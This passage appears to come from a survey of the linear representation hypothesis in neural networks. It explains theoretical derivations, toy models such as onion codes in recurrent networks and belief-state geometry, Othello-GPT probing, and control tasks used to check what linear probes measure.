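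The network assigns a vector f to each context and a vector g to each word, and the word's score is the dot product f·g. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training minimises cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next.

Jiang and colleagues adapt the definition by Park, Choe and Veitch that requires a concept's differences to be parallel but lets them vary in length. If two concepts meet this definition and have different directions, their effects must add. The interaction term is the difference between two displacements of the first concept, so it lies along the first concept's direction. It is also the difference between two displacements of the second concept, so it lies along the second concept's direction. Only the zero vector lies along both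 directions, so the interaction term is zero.

Matching odds can produce parallel displacements. As noted earlier, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen" is f·(g_king − g_queen). Suppose the odds of male to female are 3 to 2 whenever the context leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. Then f·(g_king − g_queen) and f·(g_man − g_woman) both equal ln 1.5, or about 0.41, for every such context. The two difference vectors are therefore equal, except for any part at right angles to all of these context vectors. The condition holds if concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they often aren't. For example, men make up a larger share of rulers in history books than of people in general.

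Jiang and colleagues' main contribution is a second derivation, which doesn't require matching odds. It uses contexts that do settle gender. In a context that requires a female word, the probability of "king" divided by that of "queen" should be close to zero. This ratio is

exp(f_female · (g_king − g_queen)),

which approaches zero only if the dot product falls towards minus infinity. In a context that requires a male word, the dot product has to rise towards plus infinity. Training therefore keeps lengthening the difference g_king − g_queen while turning it towards a direction that separates the two context vectors.

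Earlier research had shown that gradient descent, the standard training method, settles on the direction that separates the two context vectors by the widest margin. The difference between "man" and "woman" has to separate the same two context vectors, so it ends up pointing the same way as the first difference. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between the two differences approaches 1. If training also adjusts the context vectors, and all the vectors start out equally long and at right angles to each other, the difference between the male and female context vectors lines up with both differences too.

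These proofs need strong assumptions. All concepts are binary, and every combination of them has its own word. The gradient-descent theorems cover only the part of the training problem in which a context determines a single concept, and they describe the limit of infinite training. The model also contains no transformer, since f is a lookup table with a freely adjustable vector for every context. Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage because it means linear structure doesn't depend on the architecture. But a real network has to compute its context vectors from the text with a shared set of weights, and it may be unable to place them where the theorems require.

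In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them, displacements for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and nearly 1. The result held when Jiang and colleagues left out some of the contexts or words, and when they changed the optimiser. In the language model LLaMA-2-7B, they compared the displacement between French and Spanish versions of the same passages with word-vector displacements for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish displacement matched related concepts better than unrelated ones, although the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

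### The last layer and the middle layers

Like the causal inner product, this derivation applies only to the last layer, but most of the experimental evidence comes from other layers. According to Lee and colleagues, probes and steering vectors for sentiment and toxicity work best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for traits including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. The non-linear structures in the survey were most often in the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones.

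The last-layer theorems can't be extended to earlier layers, since a middle layer could encode features nonlinearly and later layers could make the encoding linear. Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why linear structure is clearer in the middle layers. The discrepancy may arise partly because the theorems are about parallel displacements, while most of these experiments measured probe accuracy or steering effects, neither of which requires displacements to be parallel.

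### How alignment changes during training

In Jiang and colleagues' theorems, displacements become parallel in the limit of infinitely long training. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) instead calculate the whole course of training for a very simple network. Its inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They track α, the cosine between the circle-to-square displacement for red objects and the corresponding displacement for blue objects, which is 1 when the two are parallel. In code B, the equivalent cosine is 1 for the question attribute and 0 for tense.

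Any code for two binary attributes is the sum of a constant, a part that depends on shape, a part that depends on colour, and a part that depends on their combination. The combination part is the interaction term, up to a constant factor. Let ν be the squared length of the combination part divided by the squared length of the shape part. If the parts are at right angles, as Yang and colleagues assume, then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

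The network has two layers of weights and no non-linear neurons, and Yang and colleagues assume that its output layer always has the best possible weights for the current hidden layer. At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ is the value of ν for the inputs and ν_y is its value for the targets that the network learns to predict. If the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, ν_y is 0 and the displacements become exactly parallel. If νₓ is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, then α ends at only 0.33. Yang and colleagues note that ν_y may be substantial in next-word prediction, so perfect alignment is not guaranteed for language models even in this idealised setting.

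The size of the initial weights affects the path α takes but not its final value. If νₓν_y is below 1 and α starts below its final value, α overshoots and then comes back down. With very small initial weights, α gets close to 1 and stays there for a long time, and this time grows without limit as the initial weights shrink. At any ordinary stopping point, such a network would have an almost perfectly linear code, even though further training would eventually make it less linear.

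Adding hidden layers raises the final α in the last hidden layer if the targets have a higher α than the inputs. In the example above, this value rises from 0.33 with one hidden layer to 0.53 with six, and the limit is 0.6, the α of the targets. Within a network, α changes steadily from the input to the last hidden layer, so the model can't produce a peak in the middle and doesn't explain the pattern that Lee and colleagues describe.

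Yang and colleagues extend part of the theory to very wide two-layer networks with non-linear neurons. They prove that two common types of non-linearity never move α further from zero, and generally move it closer. This fits the earlier example in which one non-linear neuron created the whole interaction term of code B.

They also tested the prediction on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, by replacing the non-linear function in the MLP just before the final residual stream with one that passes its input through unchanged. Alignment improved for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as English to Spanish. Linear probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point. In small image networks, alignment increased with depth and decreased with the size of the initial weights, as the theory predicts. Exact solutions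 for deep non-linear networks are not yet available.

### Frequency in the training data

Some features in the same model are much more linear than others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in the training data. For each factual relation they studied, such as the one between a country and its capital, they tried to find a single affine map, Ws + b, from the middle-layer vector s for the subject ("France") to the last-layer vector from which the model produces the object ("Paris"). They estimated W and b from the derivatives of the model's computation at eight examples.

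They tested a map by using it to edit a subject's vector so that the model would give the answer for a different subject. For instance, editing the vector for Miles Davis should make the model predict that he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The score for a relation is the proportion of edits that succeed. A high score means that one affine map describes the whole relation well, which is different from separate features adding within one activation vector.

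Merullo and colleagues applied this test to the language models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B at eight stages of training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and to the finished GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. They also counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training data. This count correlated with the score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. The average score was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together at least about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This held whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

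A model can also retrieve facts in a way that a single affine map doesn't capture, as OLMo-7B evidently does for many stars and their constellations. It named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but only 44 per cent of the edits for this relation succeeded. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in its training data.

The relationship between linearity and frequency partly carries over between models. Merullo and colleagues used measures of how linear a relation is in OLMo-7B to train a statistical model that predicts how often the relation's objects appear in the training data. When they applied it to GPT-J, 65 per cent of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42 per cent for a version that used the language model's output probabilities and accuracy.

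But a correlation doesn't show that frequency causes linear structure. Models also tend to answer questions about frequent relations more accurately, and accuracy correlated with the score at 0.74 in OLMo-7B. Common relations might also just be easier for current methods to detect. The correlation with frequency was only 0.42 for eight relations based on common sense rather than facts, though counts of words appearing together may poorly measure how often a text expresses such a relation. A direct test would require retraining the same model on data with different frequencies, which Merullo and colleagues did not do because of the cost.

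## Small networks whose code is known

In a large language model, researchers don't know in advance which features the network stores, so a code that seems non-linear may just mean that they chose the wrong features. Small networks avoid much of this problem because researchers can write the code by hand, or choose a task or data source that determines what the network has to store. They can then compare the activations with the known answer.

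### Packing two numbers into one

In an appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues construct a non-linear code by hand. It packs two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into the single number

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where Z is a whole number and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With Z = 3, the rounding keeps only which third of the range x falls in, and y sets the position within that third. If x = 0.5 and y = 0.4, then 3x = 1.5, which rounds down to 1, so t = 1.4/3, or about 0.467.

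To decode t, we multiply it by 3 and get 1.4. The whole part, 1, means that x lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so the best guess is 0.5. The remainder gives y = 0.4 exactly. The guess for x is right here, but x = 0.35 would have produced the same t and the same guess.

If x and y are independent and evenly spread, the average squared error is (1/3)²/12 = 1/108, all of it from x. Keeping only y and always guessing 0.5 for x gives an error of 1/12, nine times as large. Storing the average of x and y also gives a total error of 1/12. Ordinary neurons can only approximate the rounding function's sudden jumps with steep ramps, but the scheme still beat both linear alternatives when the ramps were 0.1 wide.

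The code is non-linear in only one of the two senses discussed earlier. Since t = ⌊3x⌋/3 + y/3, the contributions of x and y add, with no interaction term. Scaling fails because raising x from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves t unchanged, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 1/3. If we take "which third x is in" as the feature instead of x, scaling holds too. Even then, no linear probe can recover y from t, because y climbs from 0 to 1 three times as t goes from 0 to 1.

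Elhage and colleagues doubt that large models use such schemes widely. The network would have to unpack t before using x or y, so packing would be worthwhile only to save room in the residual stream across many layers. Packing may also be hard to learn, because the ramps need fine tuning and the packing has to match the unpacking. They estimate that packing and unpacking with Z = 3 would take 36 neurons in total, whereas superposition already stores sparse features efficiently when there are many dimensions. They say this comparison is partly intuition. If a model did use such a code, they expect that researchers could reverse-engineer the unpacking like any other computation, unless the model did complex computations on the numbers while they were still packed.

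### Magnitude codes in recurrent networks

Training can produce a code that resembles this one. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied gated recurrent units (GRUs). A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single state vector h after each. In a GRU, the update is

h_new = (1 − z)h_old + zu,

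where u is the proposed new content and z is a "gate" between 0 and 1, with a separate value for each entry of h.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to read up to nine symbols, drawn at random from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. Each network had a state vector, h, with between 48 and 1,024 entries, and all the information had to pass through h at the end of the input. The smallest network repeated 95 per cent of test sequences without error, the next smallest 97 per cent, and the others almost all.

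They first guessed that each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of h and an assignment of the rotated dimensions to positions. They then replaced one position's part of h with the same part from another sequence, and checked whether the network's output changed only at that position. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both kinds of swap failed in networks of the two smallest sizes.

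The gates suggested another explanation. In the largest network, the gates of different entries close sharply at different times, so different entries hold different symbols. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates close gradually and together, so each symbol enters h at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this second arrangement an onion representation.

They also built a simple version in which the scale shrinks by a factor of 0.4 at each step. If each symbol has a fixed vector e, the sequence b, d, b becomes

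h = e_b + 0.4e_d + 0.16e_b = 1.16e_b + 0.4e_d.

The largest component is b, so the network outputs b. It then receives its own output as the next input and subtracts e_b, which leaves 0.16e_b + 0.4e_d. Now d is largest, so the network outputs d. Subtracting 0.4e_d leaves 0.16e_b, and the network outputs the final b. This works for any sequence because the scales of all later symbols add up to less than the scale of the current one.

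To test for such a code in the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues replaced a symbol by adding the difference between the new symbol's vector and the old one's, multiplied by a scale for that position. They learned the vectors and scales from data. These are the proportions of edits that produced the right sequence:

| Entries in h | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
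| Swapping subspaces for single positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Swapping subspaces for neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding a scaled difference | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Fixing the scaling parameters instead of learning them reduced accuracy to 21 per cent. The scaled edit also works in the largest networks, which have linear subspaces, probably because it can scale each entry differently and so approximate the sharp gates. Its success alone therefore isn't enough to show that a network uses an onion code. The evidence for an onion code is that the scaled edit works in the smallest networks while both linear swaps fail.

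Probes gave the same result. In the ordinary 64-entry networks, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence 1 per cent of the time, a non-linear probe 4 per cent, and a probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time 97 per cent.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use an onion code because they lack room for a linear one. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a linear code has to distinguish 270 combinations, whereas an onion code needs only 30 directions. But they also trained 64-entry networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence. These networks also solved the task, and swapping subspaces for neighbouring pairs worked 95 per cent of the time. So lack of room alone doesn't explain the onion code. The feedback also matters, because the network needs it to peel off the layers.

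Csordás and colleagues present the onion code as a counterexample to the strong linear hypothesis, and Lee and colleagues list it as one in their survey. Under the definitions used here, it is a counterexample to scaling but not to addition. In the simple version, "d in second place" contributes 0.4e_d whatever the other symbols are, so the interaction term is zero. The successful edit in the trained networks also adds a vector that doesn't depend on the other symbols. Scaling fails because a weaker e_d means d comes later in the sequence, not that d is less strongly present. The positions also don't have their own subspaces, which is why linear probes and swaps fail.

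The result may not carry over to transformers. A GRU must store the whole sequence in one vector, while a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier positions. The GRU also removes the code's layers from a state that it carries from step to step, whereas a transformer builds a new residual stream at each position. Finally, the code suits only sequences that the network reads out in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they suspect that similar codes could arise there because large language models have to fit very many features into a relatively small residual stream.

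A later paper, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), provides only indirect evidence against onion codes. It examines five attention heads that write a token's position into a transformer's residual stream. These heads could have used the length of the vectors they write to indicate position, but length was only weakly correlated with position. The vectors instead followed a smooth curve in two dimensions. The evidence is indirect because it concerns how a transformer stores position itself, not how it stores a sequence of symbols.

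### Belief states in small transformers

Another way to know the answer in advance is to generate the training data from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can calculate the probability of each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. Before any symbol appears, the belief state is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With their settings, seeing an A changes it to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A then changes it to about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), while a B would change it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The three probabilities add up to 1, so every belief state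 is a point in a triangle. The points an observer can reach form a fractal, with similar patterns at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-entry residual stream to predict the next symbol. They fitted an affine map, Wh + c, from the final residual stream to the correct belief state. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and persisted when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the map sent all the activations to the centre of the triangle.

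The result shows that an intricate shape can be linearly decodable. It does not test addition, because a belief state in Mess3 is a single two-dimensional feature. There is also a simpler explanation for the fractal. In this process, the probability that the next symbol is A is

0.114 + 0.659b₁,

where b₁ is the probability of the first hidden state, and the same formula links the other two symbols to the other two states. The next-symbol probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal, and the network has to predict those probabilities anyway. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that no linear probe can distinguish the two in Mess3.

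A second process in the 2024 experiments does separate belief states from next-bit probabilities. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues couldn't recover these belief states linearly from any single layer, but they could when they joined the activations of all the layers. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-bit probabilities (0.31).

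This is weaker evidence for a linear code than the Mess3 result, since no single activation vector contains the whole belief state in linear form. A map from hundreds of entries to only 36 points also has a lot of freedom to fit them. But the task doesn't require a linear code. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

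Balcells and colleagues extended the comparison to six open language models by prompting them with long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the activations predicted the belief states better than the true next-symbol probabilities did, so the language models had stored more than their next prediction.

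Linear maps decoded the logarithms of the next-symbol probabilities from the same activations about as well as they decoded the belief states, although the logarithms are a nonlinear function of the belief state. In thousands of dimensions, a quantity and a nonlinear function of it can both be linearly decodable. Decoding belief states with a linear map therefore doesn't prove that the network stores the belief states themselves.

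Other experiments use more realistic data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a model trained on text with eight planted hidden states, arranged in a ring, represented the belief state in linearly readable form. But a control model that had seen the eight states equally often came within about 0.08 of the first model's R², so knowing how the states follow one another accounts for only a small part of the fit.

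### One joint belief or several separate ones

Testing whether beliefs about different things add requires a process with several parts. Suppose two independent hidden switches are on with probabilities p and q. A network could store p and q separately, or it could store a joint belief, which lists the probabilities of all four combinations: pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). A linear probe can recover p or q from either code, since each is a sum of entries in the joint list. For example, p is the sum of the first two. But only the separate code is additive, because in the joint code, raising p by 0.1 changes the first entry by 0.1q, which depends on the other switch.

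The joint code also fills more dimensions than the separate one, three rather than two. The gap grows quickly with the number of parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single vocabulary of 432 tokens, so nothing in a token showed that there were five parts. The joint belief varies in 242 dimensions and the separate beliefs in only 10.

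After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the transformer's activations. The separate code would need 10 dimensions and the joint code 135. Results were similar in larger networks, whose 480-entry residual streams had ample room for the joint code. Linear maps recovered the beliefs about each of the five processes, and the subspaces for different processes were nearly at right angles to each other.

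The probes and the dimension count together are much better evidence for addition than either would be alone. Suppose that an affine map recovers ten numbers exactly from activation vectors that fill only ten dimensions, and that none of the numbers is a weighted sum of the others. The map then has an affine inverse within those ten dimensions, so each number must add a separate contribution to the activation vector. But the real measurements are only approximate, and the remaining 5 per cent of the variance could include interaction terms.

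Shai and colleagues also made the separate code inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and the best predictions require the joint belief. The activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to ten when 20 per cent of tokens were random, but later spread into more dimensions when the share was higher. This suggests that training tends to produce an additive code at first, even when that code is less accurate, but can later depart from it.

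Recurrent networks gave partly similar results, so not all recurrent networks learn the onion code. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the linear probing result to two processes that influence each other. A linear probe recovered the beliefs about both processes with an R² of at least 0.992.

### Circles made from yes-or-no features

The shape of a code can also mislead. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it, on lists of which words occur in passages of Wikipedia. Each of 10,000 common words has an entry x that is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The network compresses the list to h = Wx and rebuilds it as

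max(0, WᵀWx + c),

where c is a list of constants. The features are known, and the code for them is linear by construction.

Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between features can help a network when words tend to occur together, whereas the usual account of superposition treats overlap as noise that the network has to filter out. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, the presence of "December" raises the reconstructed value for "Christmas", which is often correct. Overlap with other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the test passages that contained it. The cut-off at zero and a negative constant suppress most false positives.

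The same mechanism arranges the months in a circle. In Wikipedia, "January" occurs more often with "December" and "February" than with "August". In a network that compressed the 10,000 words to 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed an ordered circle when plotted along their two main axes. The raw word data produced a similar circle without a network. In an ideal version, the directions are 30 degrees apart and sum to zero, so a passage that mentions every month doesn't falsely suggest "Christmas".

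A linear decoder recovered the twelve month features with an R² of 0.98. The circle is therefore compatible with twelve separate one-dimensional features that add, and doesn't require a single feature that runs around it. Similar circles in large language models could have the same origin, but this experiment can't show that they do. It also can't show that training favours linear codes, because the encoder can only produce linear ones.

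The number of entries in h also affects the shape. In a synthetic version with twelve features, the circle appeared when h had fewer than six entries. With six to ten entries, the network arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it placed them all at right angles. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours shared structure because storing every feature separately requires larger weights overall.

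### Values stored along a direction

Some circles and maps arise without any correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the data did not link particular cities. A linear probe fitted to some cities' vectors still predicted the coordinates of other cities with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions and replaced the rest of each vector with its average, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. Removing the coordinate directions instead reduced it to 22 per cent.

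A network that adds whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113 gave similar results. It represents each number as an angle and stores the angle's cosine and sine along separate directions. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features, as opposed to presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is present.

Some researchers argue that value-coding features may be exceptions to mathematical linearity. For example, an angle of 60 degrees can be represented by its cosine, 0.5, and its sine, about 0.87. Doubling both gives 1 and about 1.73, which are not the cosine and sine of any angle and don't represent a stronger 60 degrees. Adding the pairs for 60 and 120 degrees gives 0 and about 1.73, which represents neither both angles nor their sum.

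Whether this counts against the linear hypothesis depends on what x₁ and x₂ represent in x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. If they can be any quantities, the code is linear, because cosine and sine each have a direction and their contributions add. The code is not linear under Olah's definition, which requires x₁ and x₂ to measure how strongly a feature is present. Doubling a city's westward coordinate, for example, gives the coordinates of a different place rather than a stronger version of the same feature.

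## What probes can and cannot show

Researchers can't design a large language model's encoding by hand or dictate what it has to store, so they usually look for a feature by training a linear probe. A successful probe shows that the feature is linearly decodable. To find out whether the feature also combines with others by addition, researchers need more evidence, such as whether the probe still works under conditions missing from its training data and how much of the activation vector the feature accounts for.

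### Training and scoring a probe

To train a linear probe for the past tense, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the network and records each sentence's activation vector h at a chosen layer. The probe computes a reading, wᵀh + c, and converts it into a probability of past tense, 1/(1 + e^(−reading)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant c until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. For a property with several values, the probe computes one reading per value and picks the value with the highest reading. For a quantity, such as a city's latitude, the reading is the estimate, and training minimises its average squared error.

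The researcher then scores the probe on new inputs, usually by accuracy for categories and by R² for quantities. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the quantity, so a probe that always guesses the average gets 0. Accuracy needs a baseline. If 90 per cent of the sentences are in the present tense, a probe that always answers "present" is right 90 per cent of the time. Another useful baseline is the score of the same kind of probe fitted to an untrained copy of the network, since even random weights preserve some information about the input.

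Code B stores present- and past-tense statements at (1, 0) and (2, 0), and present- and past-tense questions at (0, 1) and (0, 2). As shown earlier, linear probes for tense and for questions both score 100 per cent on it, although the two attributes don't add: changing present to past moves a statement by (1, 0) but a question by (0, 1). A larger test set wouldn't reveal this if it contained only the same four kinds of sentence.

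### Testing a probe under new conditions

The problem shows up if the researcher trains the tense probe only on statements. The probe then checks only the first entry and classifies every question as present tense. A probe trained only on questions checks the second entry instead and fails on statements in the same way.

A transfer test means training a probe in one condition and testing it in another. It is relevant to addition because, in an additive code, a change of tense moves h by the same vector W in statements and questions. The reading of any linear probe with weight vector w therefore changes by the same amount, wᵀW, in both.

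Even when a code is linear, a probe trained on one condition may need a different threshold in another. In the linear code (a + b, b), a marks the past tense and b marks a question. The statements are at (0, 0) and (1, 0), so a probe trained on them checks whether the first entry is above 0.5. The questions are at (1, 1) and (2, 1), so the probe classifies both as past tense. Subtracting each condition's average vector first fixes this, but it doesn't help in code B, where tense has no effect on the first entry of a question.

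Passing a transfer test doesn't show that features add, either. In code B, a question probe trained on present-tense sentences compares the two entries and works just as well on past-tense sentences. But turning a statement into a question moves h twice as far in the past tense as in the present. The probe transfers as long as the displacement crosses its boundary in the right direction, while addition requires the displacement to be identical in both tenses.

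Training a probe in a single condition can also leave it unclear which feature the probe has learned. The question attribute b is always 0 for statements, so tense has the same value as the exclusive-or of tense and b. If the network stores both properties along separate directions, a probe trained on statements may rely on either one. Any weight it puts on the exclusive-or will push its predictions toward the wrong tense on questions, where the exclusive-or is the opposite of tense.

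### Whose disc is it?

The Othello network mentioned earlier shows how much can depend on the choice of feature. Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of moves, never the board, and learned to predict a legal next move.

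Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. The rate was 0.02 per cent for a model whose training games used only three of the four possible opening moves, so memorised games can't explain the result.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 per cent at every layer, and at least 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer of neurons had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer. On the untrained network, the error rate of these probes never fell below 25 per cent, so they were not simply computing the board from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network had a non-linear representation of the board.

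In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed that some of the network's neurons were active on every other move. One responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another during one player's turns, and to the reverse colours during the other's. This suggested that the network represented whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. That would make sense because the network predicts moves for both sides, and swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's.

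Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested this with linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty". These are the percentages of squares that each kind of probe classified correctly, with layers counted from 0:

| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
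| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

The linear colour probe may have learned almost nothing about colour. In an average position about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 75 per cent.

To see why the colour probe fails, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal, so its colour is their exclusive-or, up to which colour counts as 1. If the network stores the two properties additively, then

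h = mW_m + tW_t

plus contributions from the rest of the board. The four combinations form a parallelogram, with black discs at two opposite corners and white discs at the other two. No straight line separates them, for the same reason that no linear probe could find the question attribute in code C. Nanda speculated that the non-linear probe had read m and t and then computed their exclusive-or.

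A transfer test supports this account. Nanda trained one colour probe on positions where black was about to move and another on positions where white was. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own positions. Each was also fairly accurate on the other probe's positions once its answers for black and white were swapped, though less so in the corners. The weights of the two probes were almost exact negatives of each other. If the network had a fixed direction for "black", the two probes would have been similar.

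This was a success for the linear hypothesis. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had expected the representation itself to be non-linear.

But according to Nanda's account, the prediction didn't specify the feature, which was found only after a search through the neurons. Redescribing features in this way can make the hypothesis hard to refute, although here the redescription is simple, applies to all 64 squares, and follows from the symmetry of the game. Nanda and colleagues admit that other cases could be less clear. If a network computing gravity had a neuron whose activation equaled the square of a distance, one could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

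Other studies suggest that the finding doesn't depend on one analysis. Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found a linear representation of the opponent's pieces. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features.

Still, probe accuracy of 99 per cent shows only that each square is linearly decodable. One square's contribution to the activation could depend on the contents of another, as tense's contribution depends on the question attribute in code B, without making either probe less accurate. Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's predicted moves by adding probe directions to its activations, but this is mainly evidence that the model uses what the probes detect.

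In language models, it can be hard to find a feature whose direction stays fixed. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines directions that track whether a statement is factual. Claims that a probe classified as factual at the start of a conversation could be classified as non-factual later, and vice versa. This happened to claims related to the conversation, while the classification of generic facts mostly stayed the same.

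The direction may change its meaning during the conversation, or it may always have represented something closer to "true in this conversation", which matches "factual" only at the beginning. Similarly, "black" matches "mine" only when black is about to move. High accuracy at the start of a conversation is consistent with both explanations.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself, using information in h that is only loosely related to the feature. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Their main example was a probe that read the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and labelled all its occurrences accordingly. A probe can learn these labels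 only by recognising and memorising individual words. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it was also much better at memorising arbitrary labels, so its advantage is no evidence of non-linear structure in ELMo. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity, the gap between their accuracy on real labels and on arbitrary ones, was higher on the second. This may be because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

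Later researchers objected to parts of this method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its control label never changes. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task, which makes that task quite unlike the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, and reports that this requires less tuning of the probe.

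Researchers still use controls, often ones that target a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's chain of reasoning will lead to success. Copying works more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one language model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

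Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes a property. They may be right, but a representation can encode a property without adding a vector for it. Four points can be given yes-or-no labels in 16 ways. A linear probe can learn 14 of these in code A, where tense and question each have their own entry, and the corresponding 14 in code B. A comparison with random labels therefore can't distinguish the two codes.

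### Linear readout from random features

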